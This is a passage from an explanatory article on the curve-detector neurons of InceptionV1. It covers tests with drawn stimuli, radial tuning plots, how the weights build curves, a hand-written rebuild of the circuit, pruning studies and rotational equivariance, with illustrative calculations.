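Biological neurons seem to behave more smoothly. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, found bell-shaped tuning in the brain areas that process visual form, across a wide range of image changes. But the comparison is loose, because recordings from living cells are noisy and could hide streaks this fine.

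### Colour and filled shapes

The team also varied properties that shouldn't matter if the neurons detect curves in general. It drew some shapes in colour, filled others in, and changed the background. These variations test invariance, which means that the response stays the same when the input changes.

Filled shapes test whether a neuron needs a thin line. A drawn line has two edges close together, with the background on both sides, while the boundary of a filled disc is a single edge with a different shade on each side. A neuron that needed a thin line would respond to the outline of a disc but not to the filled disc. The colour drawings test whether the neuron depends on a particular colour, as it might if it had learned to detect oranges.

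A curve of almost any appearance can make the neuron fire, but its appearance still affects how strongly the neuron responds. The team reported that these tests confirmed what the photographs had suggested, that curve detectors are invariant to cosmetic properties. This can't be strictly true of the strength of the response, because combing raises it and a change of colour at the boundary probably does too.

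### From angles to curves

A curve detector tolerates a wide range of radii and even responds partially to straight edges, so it might respond to almost any shape with the right orientation. The team couldn't draw every shape, so it chose angles as a test case. An angle has two straight sides and a corner, and it points in a direction just as an arc bulges in one.

The team varied the angles in much the same way as the curves. The active region was two separate lines instead of the filled triangle seen with curves, and the response was strongest where the lines touched.

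Geometry explains the pattern. Bending a straight line at its middle so that each half tilts by δ degrees, then turning the whole figure by θ degrees, puts one side at θ + δ and the other at θ − δ. If the neuron responds when a side lies along the tangent of its preferred curve, which is at 0 degrees, it responds when θ = −δ or θ = δ. On a plot of θ against δ, these are two straight lines that meet at δ = 0, where the line is unbent.

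An arc that bends by the same total amount contains both of those directions and every direction in between. Some part of it matches the tangent for every θ from −δ to δ, so its active region fills the triangle between the two lines, whereas an angle produces only the outline.

This is a simplification, because it treats the neuron as if it responded to only one tangent. But it fits the team's explanation of the strongest response, which is that the angle there most resembles a curve in the neuron's preferred orientation. The angles also produced a weaker response on the right of the heatmap. The team explained this the same way, except that the half of the angle that inhibits the neuron faces outwards instead of inwards.

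The team then drew a series of shapes that turn an angle into a curve by rounding the corner a little more at each step. With each step, the strongest response increased and the space between the two lines filled in. This is better evidence than the angles alone that the neuron responds to curves and not only to the direction of an edge, because rounding the corner should otherwise have made little difference to its peak response.

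The drawings rule out a neuron that responds equally to any edge or corner in the right orientation. Olah and colleagues went further, writing that curve detectors do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

### The shapes nobody drew

The series covered arcs, angles and the shapes between them, which are a small part of what a photograph can contain. It didn't include S-curves, spirals, ellipses or nested arcs. It also left out arcs with short perpendicular lines, which would have allowed a direct measurement of how much combing adds to the response.

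Oleskiw (2014) describes a more varied set of stimuli, designed by the neuroscientists Pasupathy and Connor. It has 51 closed shapes, each made by joining four to eight pieces of contour. Each piece has one of five curvatures, and each shape appears at up to eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. Because the same convex arc appears next to different neighbours, such as a corner or a hollow, researchers can test whether a neuron's response to the arc depends on the rest of the outline, which they can't do with isolated arcs. But steps of 45 degrees are far too coarse to show how ten detectors divide up the orientation circle, or to reveal thin streaks.

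In *Curve Circuits*, the team reused the drawn arcs as a standard test to compare the network's curve neurons with artificial ones they had built by hand.

### How to read a radial tuning curve

A heatmap shows one neuron in detail, but ten heatmaps are hard to compare. Cammarata proposed a more compact plot, the radial tuning curve, which wraps the orientation axis into a circle. The direction from the centre gives the drawn curve's orientation, and the distance gives the neuron's activation, which Gorton measures in standard deviations.

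A curve detector traces a petal-like shape that points towards its preferred orientation, whereas a neuron that responded equally to every orientation would trace a circle around the centre. The petal's length shows how strongly the neuron responds, and its width shows how much rotation the neuron tolerates. When all the neurons in a layer are plotted together, overlapping petals mean that a curve excites several neurons at once. An empty sector means that no neuron responds strongly to curves in that orientation.

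The plot has no axis for radius, so it must either show the responses at one radius or combine those at several. That choice affects how complete the coverage looks. The triangular heatmap shows that tight curves excite a neuron over a wider range of orientations, so a plot for tight curves would have broader petals and smaller gaps than one for flatter curves.

Researchers have since drawn radial tuning curves for other models, including a vision transformer in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*.

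### Curve detectors in four layers

The network has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, including the ten neurons in 3b. Radial tuning curves show how the detectors change from one layer to the next.

| Layer | What its curve detectors prefer | Responses away from the main orientation |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | nested small arcs, or edges with perpendicular lines | weak response 180° away |
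| 3a | single curves | weak response 180° away |
| 3b | single curves | no such second response |
| 4a | parts of objects, such as the tops of cups | two other angles, in neuron 4a:406 |

Conv2d2 has two kinds of curve detector. The team called the first kind concentric curves because they respond most strongly to several arcs with the same orientation and increasing radii. The team believed that these neurons help later ones respond to many different radii. The second kind, called combed edges, detect a long line with several short lines sticking out of it at right angles. They also respond to curves, and the network uses them to build later curve detectors, which contributes to the combing in those detectors.

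Like the detectors in 3b, those in conv2d2 respond over one continuous range of orientations. They also have a weak response, which the team called an echo, over a second range 180 degrees away. For example, a detector for arches also fires a little for bowl shapes. Layer 3a has curve detectors that don't need nested arcs and resemble those in 3b in many ways, but they still have echoes, which the 3b detectors don't.

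Receptive field size may partly explain the echoes, since a nearly straight arc is hard to tell apart from its half-turned copy. Within the 19 pixels that a conv2d2 neuron covers, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by less than one pixel. In the 59 pixels of 3a, it departs by about 8 pixels, and in the 91 pixels of 3b, by about 21. Size can't be the whole explanation, since conv2d2 detects much smaller curves than this one, and 8 pixels should be plenty to tell the arc from its copy.

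Early detectors are also less selective in general. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) notes that conv2d2 neurons that detect simple shapes still fire moderately for incomplete versions of those shapes. For example, an edge detector responds to a small curve tangent to the edge it detects. An arch detector that fires weakly for part of a bowl would fit this pattern.

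### Gaps in the ring

The radial plot for 3b shows clean petals, but they cover the circle unevenly, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. As a partial explanation, the team noted that the layer also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill the gaps. Gorton found the same gaps with her own drawn curves.

Given these gaps, the ten neurons collectively span all orientations of curves only in the sense that their preferred orientations are spread around the full circle. The team's own plot conflicts with the stronger claim that some neuron responds strongly at every orientation and radius. Each neuron's response falls off gradually, so a curve in a gap may still excite the neurons on either side a little, especially if the curve is tight. But a flat curve in the middle of a large gap might excite none of the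 ten strongly.

### A curve detector that detects cups

Layer 4a, which follows 3b, builds complicated shapes such as spirals and is the first to represent three-dimensional geometry. Several of its neurons look like curve detectors when tested with drawings, but the team thought most people would do better to regard them as detectors for particular things in the world. Many of these neurons are in the layer's 5 × 5 branch, which seems to specialize in three-dimensional shape.

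The team's example is neuron 4a:406, whose radial tuning curve looks like that of a detector for upward-facing curves, apart from confusing responses at two other angles. These responses made sense once photographs showed that the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is more like a detector for a circle tilted in depth. The rim of a cup seen this way is an ellipse, with flat arcs along the front and back and tight bends at the sides. Unsurprisingly, then, a drawn arc at the right orientation excites the neuron, and arcs at other orientations excite it less.

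The team used this case to argue that interpretation can be subjective. People usually treat an abstract shape and a coffee cup as different things, and most layers of the network separate them, but in 4a the distinction is a matter of judgement. Researchers who tested 4a:406 only with drawn arcs would have classified it as a messy curve detector, because the drawings didn't include cups.

### From drawings to photographs

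That mistake is one case of a general problem with drawn stimuli. In *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2022) point out that experimenters who use such stimuli make strong assumptions about which properties a neuron responds to and which it ignores. An experimenter who varies only orientation and radius will measure only how the neuron responds to those two properties, even if it mainly detects something else.

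Wang and Ponce describe a tuning curve as a slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. On this view, a heatmap of drawn curves is a two-dimensional slice through the space of all images. The slice may cross the side of a hill but miss its peak, as probably happened with 4a:406. To avoid this, Wang and Ponce started from images that already excited a neuron as much as possible and measured how its response fell as they changed the image.

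Another difficulty is that InceptionV1 learned from photographs, nearly all of which look unlike a single arc on a plain background. Networks can behave strangely on unfamiliar images, so a strong response to a drawing doesn't establish how the neuron responds to photographs. The response might be stronger than any that a real curve produces, because a plain background contains nothing that inhibits the neuron, while a photograph of a plate on a patterned tablecloth has the same kind of arc among many competing edges.

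For the neurons in 3b, though, other evidence supports the results from the drawings. The photographs that most excite 3b:379 contain curves in the same orientation as the drawings that most excite it, and so does its optimized image. The three methods have different weaknesses, so a single error is unlikely to explain their agreement. The drawings provide the strongest evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general, because only the drawings vary radius and appearance one at a time.

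Tests with drawn curves can't show how often the neuron misses a curve in a real scene, or how often it fires for something that nobody thought to draw. One way to connect the evidence from drawings with the evidence from photographs would be to paste drawn arcs of known radius and orientation into photographs and measure how much the surroundings weaken the response. If the response curve kept its triangular shape against natural backgrounds, the measurements on plain backgrounds would carry over fairly directly.

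### Searching for the axes automatically

The Circuits team chose to vary orientation and radius because these had seemed to matter in photographs. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, published the same year, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried to find such properties without choosing them in advance. They define a tuning dimension as a property of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons' activations. They cite curve orientation as an example that researchers had found by hand.

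They record all the activations of one layer at a random position in each of a million ImageNet photographs, then use a standard statistical technique to reduce them to a small number of components. For each component, they take 32 points between the lowest and highest observed values and optimize an image to reproduce the activations at each point. A person then looks along the row of images and decides what is changing.

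Dey and colleagues first tried this on 28 artificial edge filters whose frequency, angle and phase they had set. Independent component analysis, which separates data into components that vary independently, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis, which requires its components to be at right angles, did not recover the filters' angle, and two other techniques produced nothing meaningful. On the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent component analysis recovered every property the researchers had expected, including four kinds of colour contrast.

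The method still relies on human judgement, because someone has to name what changes in the images. Dey and colleagues had no numerical measure of success, and they warn that people are more likely to notice a change they already expect. They also stopped before the layers that contain curve detectors. Interpreting one component takes about two minutes, and later layers have at least 192 neurons and no clear list of properties to check against.

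Curve orientation would be an awkward case for this method because each component runs along a line from a lowest to a highest value, whereas the orientations of a curve form a circle. The artificial filters didn't test this, because their angles covered only a quarter-turn. A search for curve orientation would probably have to look for two components together to represent the full circle.

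## How do the weights compute a curve, and did rebuilding the circuit confirm the reading?

Photographs and drawings show what makes a curve detector fire, but not how the network detects a curve. That depends on the weights, and anyone can read every weight in InceptionV1. Neuroscientists have much less information about the connections they study. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that a map of the connections in a brain shows which cells are linked, but not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly.

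### Making hidden weights readable

Researchers often display the weights of a network's first layer as small colour images, which is possible because these weights multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels. A neuron in 3b combines the outputs of 256 neurons in 3a, so a weight of 0.4 from neuron 81 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what neuron 81 detects. Voss and colleagues knew of nobody before the Circuits project who had read algorithms from the weights between hidden layers.

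Researchers have compared understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the analyst has to invent names for the values the program stores. An image optimized to activate a neuron can serve as that neuron's name. A picture of an arch is easier to remember than a number, and software can generate a picture for every neuron.

Once the neurons have names, the weights can be laid out in space. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four indices:

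*W*[*x*, *y*, *i*, *j*]

Here *i* is the input neuron, *j* is the output neuron, and *x* and *y* give the position of the input relative to the output. Fixing *i* and *j* leaves a small grid of numbers, which shows where the first neuron must fire to excite or inhibit the second. For example, window detectors excite the car detector in one of the network's middle layers when they fire at the top of the grid, and wheel detectors excite it when they fire at the bottom.

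A neuron in 3b has 256 such grids, one for each neuron in 3a. The team usually looked only at the strongest ones. Its online catalogue of the early layers ranks each neuron's grids by the square root of the sum of their squared weights and lists the top 50.

This method depends on the neurons being named correctly. If an input neuron is polysemantic, its grid doesn't show which of its meanings matters to the next neuron. Olah's talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, put the team's coverage of early vision at about 80%, so roughly a fifth of the neurons that might feed a curve detector had no reliable name.

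Another difficulty is that some important relations run through an intermediate layer, such as the small one that compresses the output of 3a for the curve detectors. The team multiplied out the weights across such layers and called the results expanded weights. In practice, a program computes them as gradients after replacing each non-linear step with the closest linear one.

An expanded weight can be zero even when the connection is strong. Suppose an input *h* feeds two middle neurons, one computing max(0, *h*) and the other max(0, −*h*), and an output neuron adds them. The output is |*h*|, which depends entirely on *h*, but the expanded weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in detectors for object boundaries, which respond to a change between coarse and fine texture in either direction. The same arrangement occurs at the start of the curve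 circuit, so researchers have to follow that circuit one layer at a time.

### From stripes to lines

Many neurons in the first layer, conv2d0, are Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges:

*g*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−(*u*² + *v*²) / 2*s*²) cos(2π*u*/λ)

where *u* is the distance across the stripes, *v* is the distance along them, λ is their spacing and *s* sets the size of the patch. It responds to a line or edge that runs along its stripes and falls in the right place. InceptionV1's versions are messier than those of newer networks, but they still mostly come in pairs, in which one filter has light stripes where the other has dark ones.

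The next layer, conv2d1, adds together the two Gabor filters in a pair and others of similar orientation. The resulting detector responds to an edge whichever side is darker, and depends less on the edge's exact position. This layer has 1 × 1 filters, so a single weight connects each of its neurons to each neuron in the previous layer, and there is no spatial grid of weights to draw.

Conv2d2 is the first of these layers that can detect spatial arrangements of edges, because its filters cover 3 × 3 positions. About a quarter of its 192 neurons are line detectors. A detector for horizontal lines can get most of its excitation from horizontal edges in a row across its grid. A detector for a tiny arch needs edges that rise on the left, run level at the top and fall on the right.

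In these detectors and those in the layers above, the positive weight at each point along the target shape comes from an earlier detector whose orientation matches the shape's tangent, the straight line that just touches the shape there. The line detectors of conv2d2 help build the early curve detectors of 3a in this way, with the pieces spread over a larger area.

The rule may explain the echoes in these layers, the weak responses to curves turned by 180 degrees. A horizontal line detector responds equally to the top of an arch and the bottom of a bowl. Only the tilted pieces at the sides distinguish the two shapes. An early arch detector that gets much of its input from the horizontal middle piece will therefore fire weakly for a bowl.

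### From early curves to full curves

The 3b curve detectors get their main input from two families in 3a, the early curve detectors and the line detectors. Olah and colleagues describe the weights from the early curve detectors as a line of strong positive weights in the shape of the target curve, surrounded by weights that are small and negative or close to zero. The drawing below shows this pattern for a 3b neuron that responds most strongly to arches. Plus signs are positive weights, minus signs are negative weights, and dots are weights near zero.

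```
  from an early            from an early
  ARCH detector            BOWL detector

  .  .  .  .  .            .  .  .  .  .
  .  +  +  +  .            .  -  -  -  .
  +  .  .  .  +            -  .  .  .  -
  .  .  .  .  .            .  .  .  .  .
  .  .  .  .  .            .  .  .  .  .
```

The drawing is simplified and exaggerates the bend. Neighbouring positions in 3a are 8 pixels apart, so the centres of the grid's first and last columns are 32 pixels apart. Over that width, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels drops by only about 2 pixels from its middle to its ends, a quarter of the distance between rows. Much of the information about curvature must therefore come from the early detectors, each of which covers a patch up to 59 pixels wide.

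Some invented numbers show what the negative weights do. Let each plus be a weight of 2 and each minus a weight of −1. When an arch crosses the five marked positions, the early arch detectors there fire at 10, and the early bowl detectors fire at 1 because of their echoes. The 3b neuron's pre-activation is

5 × (2 × 10 − 1 × 1) = 95

A shallow bowl crosses nearly the same positions, and the two activations are reversed:

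5 × (2 × 1 − 1 × 10) = −40

The ReLU turns −40 into zero. Without the negative weights, the bowl would have given 5 × 2 × 1 = 10, and the 3b neuron would have had the same echo. If the echo is a fraction *e* of the full response, the negative weights remove it when they are larger than *e* times the positive ones. In this example, negative weights a tenth the size of the positive ones would be enough.

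This would explain why 3b has no echoes although its inputs do. It also explains why photo crops with curves in the wrong orientation gave 3b:379 more negative pre-activations than crops without any curve. The photographs and the weights are separate sources of evidence, so their agreement is a useful check on the reading.

Olah and colleagues also noticed that when an early detector's orientation is close but not identical to the 3b neuron's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the early detector fits better. This is expected from the geometry. At the two ends of the grid, the tangent of a 60-pixel arc has turned about 15 degrees in opposite directions, so an early detector turned slightly clockwise should match one end better than the other.

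In their December 2020 article, Olah and colleagues showed all sixteen weight grids between four early curve detectors and four later ones, with each set spaced 90 degrees apart. Each later neuron was excited by the early one with the same orientation and inhibited by the others, and the pattern of weights turned with the neuron. The team chose these eight neurons for their clean weights and even spacing, to make the pattern easy to see, so the grids illustrate the rule well but can't show how closely a typical pair of neurons follows it.

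The weights leaving the curve detectors provide another check. If these neurons detect curves, the next layer, 4a, should use them to detect curved shapes. Their main connections there are to detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, which would be odd if the neurons detected something like clock numerals instead.

### A network written by hand

Someone who expects to find curves might see them in almost any grid of 25 numbers. Olah asked on one of his slides how the team knew it wasn't fooling itself. One of his answers was a clean-room reimplementation, which in software means writing a program that does the same job as an existing one without consulting its code.

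Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of a new network. He worked from the team's account of the algorithm and copied none of the learned weights. The network had about 50,000 parameters and hundreds of neurons in five layers, with curve detectors in the last layer. The team called it an "artificial artificial neural network".

A short program can set so many weights because a single rule covers a whole family of neurons. One could, for example, write the weights between early and full curve detectors as

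*w*(*p*, α) = *k*(*p*) × (cos(α − τ(*p*)) − *c*)

where *p* is a position in the grid, α is the early detector's preferred orientation, and τ(*p*) is the direction in which the target curve bulges at *p*. The factor *k*(*p*) is large on the curve and close to zero elsewhere, and *c* is a small constant. If *c* is 0.2, an early detector in the matching orientation gets a weight of 0.8*k*, one at right angles gets −0.2*k* and one in the opposite orientation gets −1.2*k*. This formula is an illustration, not Olah's own, but it reproduces the signs in the sixteen grids with only a few choices by the programmer.

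For comparison, the first five layers of InceptionV1 have about two-thirds of a million weights, based on the layer sizes listed by Szegedy and colleagues. Most of those weights are for other features, such as textures and colours, so the two totals don't show what share of them the real curve circuit needs.

*Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones on drawn arcs across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues wrote that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals. Olah's slides show the two sets of detectors side by side, without a measure of fit. The artificial neurons lacked the natural ones' tolerance of colour and texture.

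### What the rebuild supports

Rebuilding the circuit was a demanding test of whether the team had found an algorithm or only suggestive pictures. A verbal explanation can leave out an essential step without anyone noticing, but a network built without that step won't work. The team's account was complete enough to produce curve detectors with roughly the right tuning for drawn arcs.

The rebuild is weaker evidence about what InceptionV1 does, because different algorithms can give the same responses. One detector could find an arch by checking tangents and another by comparing the brightness inside and outside the curve, and both might respond to the same drawings. The reading of the weights connects the rebuild to InceptionV1. It shows that the trained network contains oriented detectors joined in the pattern described, and the rebuild shows that such a pattern is enough to produce the tuning.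 Neither result rules out that other weights also contribute.

Agreement on broad tuning only modestly supports this account over others, because any reasonable curve detector would respond most to the right orientation and less to neighbouring ones. An engineer who had never seen InceptionV1 might well have built a detector with this tuning by arranging edge detectors along an arc.

The evidence would be stronger if the hand-written detectors shared the natural neurons' oddities. If hand-written 3a detectors had echoes that nobody had designed into them, that would support the explanation of echoes given above. Combing could be tested by building the detectors with and without excitation from perpendicular lines. If only the version with that excitation could tell a single curve from a texture of parallel lines, combing would look like a side effect of the circuit's design.

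The rebuild was also not a blind test, because Olah had already studied the natural neurons' weights and responses. He didn't copy the weights, but he knew what the finished neurons should do.

The rebuilt circuit's most serious limit is its lack of tolerance for differences in colour and texture. The team had included this tolerance in its claim of generality, and a curve detector needs it to work on photographs. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) themselves describe detecting curves across a wide variety of natural images as a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision. Detecting a thin arc on a plain background is far easier, so the rebuild may have reproduced only the simpler part of the algorithm.

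The trained network's weights show part of what the rebuilt circuit lacks. Some early neurons detect a change from one colour to its opposite across a boundary of a particular orientation. In Olah and colleagues' example, colour changes across a horizontal boundary excite a horizontal line detector and those across a vertical boundary inhibit it, whatever the hue. Because the line detector adds up the inputs for all the hues, it fires more for a line between red and green or between blue and yellow, and the curve detectors built from it can inherit that response.

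According to the credits of *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata traced how shape neurons take in increasingly sophisticated texture and "cosmetic" neurons from layer to layer. The team therefore knew that the trained circuit contained more than the geometry of tangents. The natural neurons have a tolerance that the artificial ones lack, so some of the weights that the simple account leaves out must be important.

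### The weights left out

Olah and colleagues described the connections from early curves and lines as the main part of the circuit, and acknowledged a long tail of smaller connections to other features. They saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Voss and colleagues usually examined the largest weights because looking at the rest becomes impractical, and they did not know how much of the computation the small ones account for.

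This matters for the purity claim, that the curve detectors have no meaningful secondary function. Activations in 3a are never negative, so leaving aside the compressing layer, only positive weights and the neuron's constant can push a 3b neuron towards firing. If all the large positive weights come from curve and line detectors, an unrelated stimulus can activate the neuron only through small weights. Unlike a collection of photographs, this argument covers stimuli that nobody thought to collect, but it works only if the small weights can't add up to a large effect.

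How much a neuron's small weights matter together depends on how their inputs vary. Suppose 100 of a neuron's 6,400 weights equal 1 and the other 6,300 equal 0.05. If all the inputs vary independently and by similar amounts, the small weights account for about 14% of the variance in the neuron's pre-activation. If an image raises every input by one unit, the large weights add 100 to the pre-activation and the small ones add 315. Real inputs fall between these extremes, because a texture such as fur excites many 3a neurons at once.

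Some of the small weights may have no function. The layer between 3a and the 5 × 5 filters has far fewer channels than 3a, so the 6,400 expanded weights can't all vary independently. A change that strengthens the connection from an early curve detector also alters the connections from other neurons that share the same channels. Some small weights could be side effects of this sharing, but their size alone doesn't show which ones.

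One alternative is to combine the weights into a few components and study those. Voss and colleagues report that a handful of components often explains much of the variation, and that two are nearly enough for a family of neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse texture. But a component can mix several meanings, just as a neuron can, and each neuron gets its own set of components, which makes it hard to connect the results across a network. Voss and colleagues hoped that training networks to have few connections would remove the small weights altogether, though they considered it speculative whether findings from such networks would apply to ordinary ones.

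### How much of a circuit does a feature need?

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) later measured how much of a network they could delete before a chosen neuron's behaviour changed. They started with a diagram like those the Circuits team draws, in which a few grids of weights connect window, wheel and car-body detectors to a car detector. They asked what justifies leaving out all the other connections, and how much of the neuron's original behaviour survives in the simplified version.

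Their method removes whole kernels, where a kernel is the grid of weights from one neuron to another. The researchers either keep a kernel's learned weights or set them all to zero. They don't retrain the network afterward, so whatever remains was already in the trained network. They aim to keep a limited number of kernels while changing the neuron's activations as little as possible. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they score each kernel separately and keep the highest-scoring ones.

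The score that worked best is the average, over all positions, of

|*a* × ∂*f*/∂*a*|

where *f* is the activation of the neuron under study and *a* is the kernel's own output at one position. The derivative measures how fast *f* changes as *a* changes, so the product estimates how much *f* would change if *a* fell to zero. A large weight from a neuron that seldom fires gets a low score. So does a large weight that leads mostly to other parts of the network.

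Hamblin and colleagues tested this score, two related ones and weight size on several networks, including Inception. In each network they randomly chose 60 neurons from the third convolutional layer onwards and computed the scores from 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels that could affect each neuron, and measured the correlation between its original activations and those of the reduced circuit. Circuits chosen with any of the three gradient-based scores preserved the neurons' behaviour better than those chosen by weight size.

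This warning about choosing connections by size, as the Circuits team did, applies only partly to the curve circuit. Weight size is a poor guide in a deep network partly because many large early weights serve other features. The Circuits team looked at the direct inputs to a neuron it had already chosen, where every weight leads to that neuron. Even there, size ignores how active the input is. A weight of 0.5 from a neuron with an average activation of 20 contributes 10 on average, while a weight of 2 from a neuron with an average activation of 1 contributes 2.

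Features varied greatly in how much of their circuit they needed. The researchers tested 896 neurons in a version of AlexNet trained to push groups of weights towards zero. With about half of the relevant kernels, every neuron's activations still correlated above 0.99 with the originals. As they removed more kernels, some neurons degraded quickly, while others were preserved with only one kernel in a thousand. A network without this training would probably be harder to reduce.

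One neuron in AlexNet's third convolutional layer had activations that stayed highly correlated with the originals when only 13 of the 12,864 preceding kernels were kept. This reduced circuit mainly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre. The neuron's optimized image had suggested a far more complex feature, so a researcher who named the neuron after that image would have misread the weights into and out of it.

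Hamblin and colleagues tested a circle detector in AlexNet with drawn quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and rotations. When they kept only the kernels that mattered most for one arc, the neuron still responded to arcs of other sizes in that rotation, but no longer to other rotations. Circuits for two different rotations shared less than 10% of their kernels. This supports the general idea that networks build round shapes from separate oriented parts. The study did not analyze the ten curve detectors separately, so its results don't show whether those neurons need few kernels or many.

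The same neuron responded negatively to right-angled corners, and the researchers could isolate kernels that produced this inhibition. A circuit diagram showing only what excites the neuron would have omitted these kernels. An account of the 3b curve detectors also has to include inhibition, since the weights that suppress responses to bowls and corners help make a neuron an arch detector.

Pruning uses the trained weights, so it avoids one weakness of the hand-written network. If a small set of kernels reproduces a neuron's activations, that part of the real network is sufficient for the images tested. The deleted kernels might still duplicate part of the computation or matter for rare images. Correlation also depends most on the strongest activations, so a reduced circuit could correlate strongly with the original while losing weak responses, where a secondary function of a curve detector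 would most likely appear.

Another of their experiments suggests how to look for one. An AlexNet neuron responded both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers extracted one circuit that preserved its response to the terriers and another that preserved its response to the cylinders. When the circuits were small, neither preserved the neuron's response to the other's images. As a control, the researchers split the images into two halves, each containing both terriers and cylinders, and the circuits extracted from the two halves behaved alike.

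One could run the same test on 3b:379, comparing clear curves with the crops that made it fire even though Cammarata had seen no curve in them. If the circuit for clear curves also preserved the neuron's responses to those crops, the crops would probably be exciting it through the same curve-detecting weights. If the responses were lost, the neuron would also be firing through other weights.

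## In what sense is the family equivariant to rotation?

The weights that build the detector for arches look much like those that build the detector for bowls, turned upside down. The responses match in the same way, since a bowl excites one neuron about as much as an arch excites the other. Olah and colleagues call this relation equivariance. The term comes from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, where a function *f* is equivariant if

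*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

for every input *x* and every transformation *g* in some set. Here *x* is an image and *f*(*x*) is the network's activations. The left side transforms the image and then computes the activations. The right side computes the activations of the original image and then transforms those.

*g* has a different meaning on each side, because it transforms pixels on one and activations on the other. Shifts are the simplest case. Neighbouring positions in 3b are 8 pixels apart, so moving the image 8 pixels to the right moves every map in 3b one position to the right, except near the borders. A move of 3 pixels has no exact counterpart, because the maps have no positions in between. Invariance is the special case in which *g* leaves the activations unchanged.

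### A turn of 36 degrees

Olah and colleagues apply the definition to the ten curve detectors at one position in the image. Here *f*(*x*) lists their responses in order of preferred orientation, and the transformations are the ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees about that position. Rotating the image by 36 degrees moves each response to the next neuron in the list, and the last response to the first neuron, so ten such rotations return both the image and the list to where they started.

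Suppose ten ideal detectors prefer 0, 36, 72 degrees and so on up to 324. Each has a bell-shaped response with a peak of 100 and a width *s* of 20 degrees. An arc at 0 degrees then produces the responses

100, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 20

and the same arc turned to 36 degrees produces

20, 100, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

which is the first list moved along by one place. The arc doesn't have to line up with a detector. At 10 degrees the responses are 88, 43, 1, then six zeros and a 7. At 46 degrees they are 7, 88, 43, 1 and six zeros, so the list has again moved by one place.

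Reordering works only for turns that are multiples of 36 degrees. An arc at 18 degrees excites the first two detectors equally, at 67 each, and the original list contains no 67. Even an ideal family of ten is therefore equivariant to only ten rotations if the responses can only be reordered. The general definition also permits rules that mix the responses, and such a rule might cover the turns in between.

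### Missing and misplaced detectors

When the team rotated photographs, each neuron's response rose as its neighbour's fell, which is roughly what the equation predicts. To say how closely a family satisfies it, one needs a measure of error. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give the simplest one, the squared distance between the two sides of the equation. Dividing by the size of the responses makes it independent of their scale:

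*E* = Σ |*f*(*g* · *x*) − *g* · *f*(*x*)|² / Σ |*f*(*x*)|²

where the sums run over a set of test images. An error of zero means that the equation holds exactly for those images.

The table shows the results for the ideal family and three damaged versions of it, for a turn of 36 degrees. It lists the first three responses and the last one; the other six are zero. The error covers arcs starting at all ten ideal orientations.

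| Family | Arc at 0° | That list moved by one | Arc at 36° | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100, 20, 0 … 20 | 20, 100, 20 … 0 | 20, 100, 20 … 0 | 0% |
| Second detector 10° off | 100, 7, 0 … 20 | 20, 100, 7 … 0 | 20, 88, 20 … 0 | 2% |
| Second detector half as strong | 100, 10, 0 … 20 | 20, 100, 10 … 0 | 20, 50, 20 … 0 | 5% |
| Second detector missing | 100, 0, 0 … 20 | 20, 100, 0 … 0 | 20, 0, 20 … 0 | 22% |

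A small error in spacing changes the result only a little, but a missing detector changes it much more, because there is no neuron to produce the response of 100 after the rotation. The equation still holds to the nearest whole number for six of the ten starting orientations, where neither the arc nor its rotated copy is close to the missing detector's orientation.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some families have "holes" where a transformed neuron is missing. The gaps in the radial plot from *Curve Detectors* suggest that the real family has some mixture of these faults. If the spacing is uneven, no single rotation takes every detector's preferred orientation to its neighbour's, because an angle that matches two close neighbours is too small to reach the next detector across a gap.

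Adding the double curve detectors to the list might not help, because each responds at two orientations and would need two places in the ring. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find curve directions in the gaps. These are better candidates, and a list that included them might satisfy the equation more closely than the ten neurons do.

### The same symmetry in the weights

If the responses of a family turn with the image, the weights that produce them should show a matching pattern. Olah and colleagues write it as

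*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*))

where *a* is a neuron in one layer, *b* is a neuron in the next, and *T* replaces each of them by its turned copy. The weight depends only on how the two neurons are placed relative to each other. For a rotation, *T* must also turn the position of *a* around the position of *b*.

The sixteen weight grids between four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced 90 degrees apart, illustrate the rule. Suppose an early arch detector two places to the left of the centre excites the later arch detector with a weight of 2. A quarter-turn clockwise turns an arch into a closing bracket and moves a position left of the centre to one above it. Under the rule, an early closing-bracket detector two places above the centre therefore excites the later closing-bracket detector, also with a weight of 2.

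If the rule holds exactly, only four of the sixteen grids are distinct: one for neurons with the same orientation, one for opposite orientations, and one each for a quarter-turn clockwise and anticlockwise. The other twelve are rotated copies of these. Understanding the four is therefore enough to understand all sixteen, which is why Olah and colleagues compare equivariance to finding one function repeated throughout a program's code.

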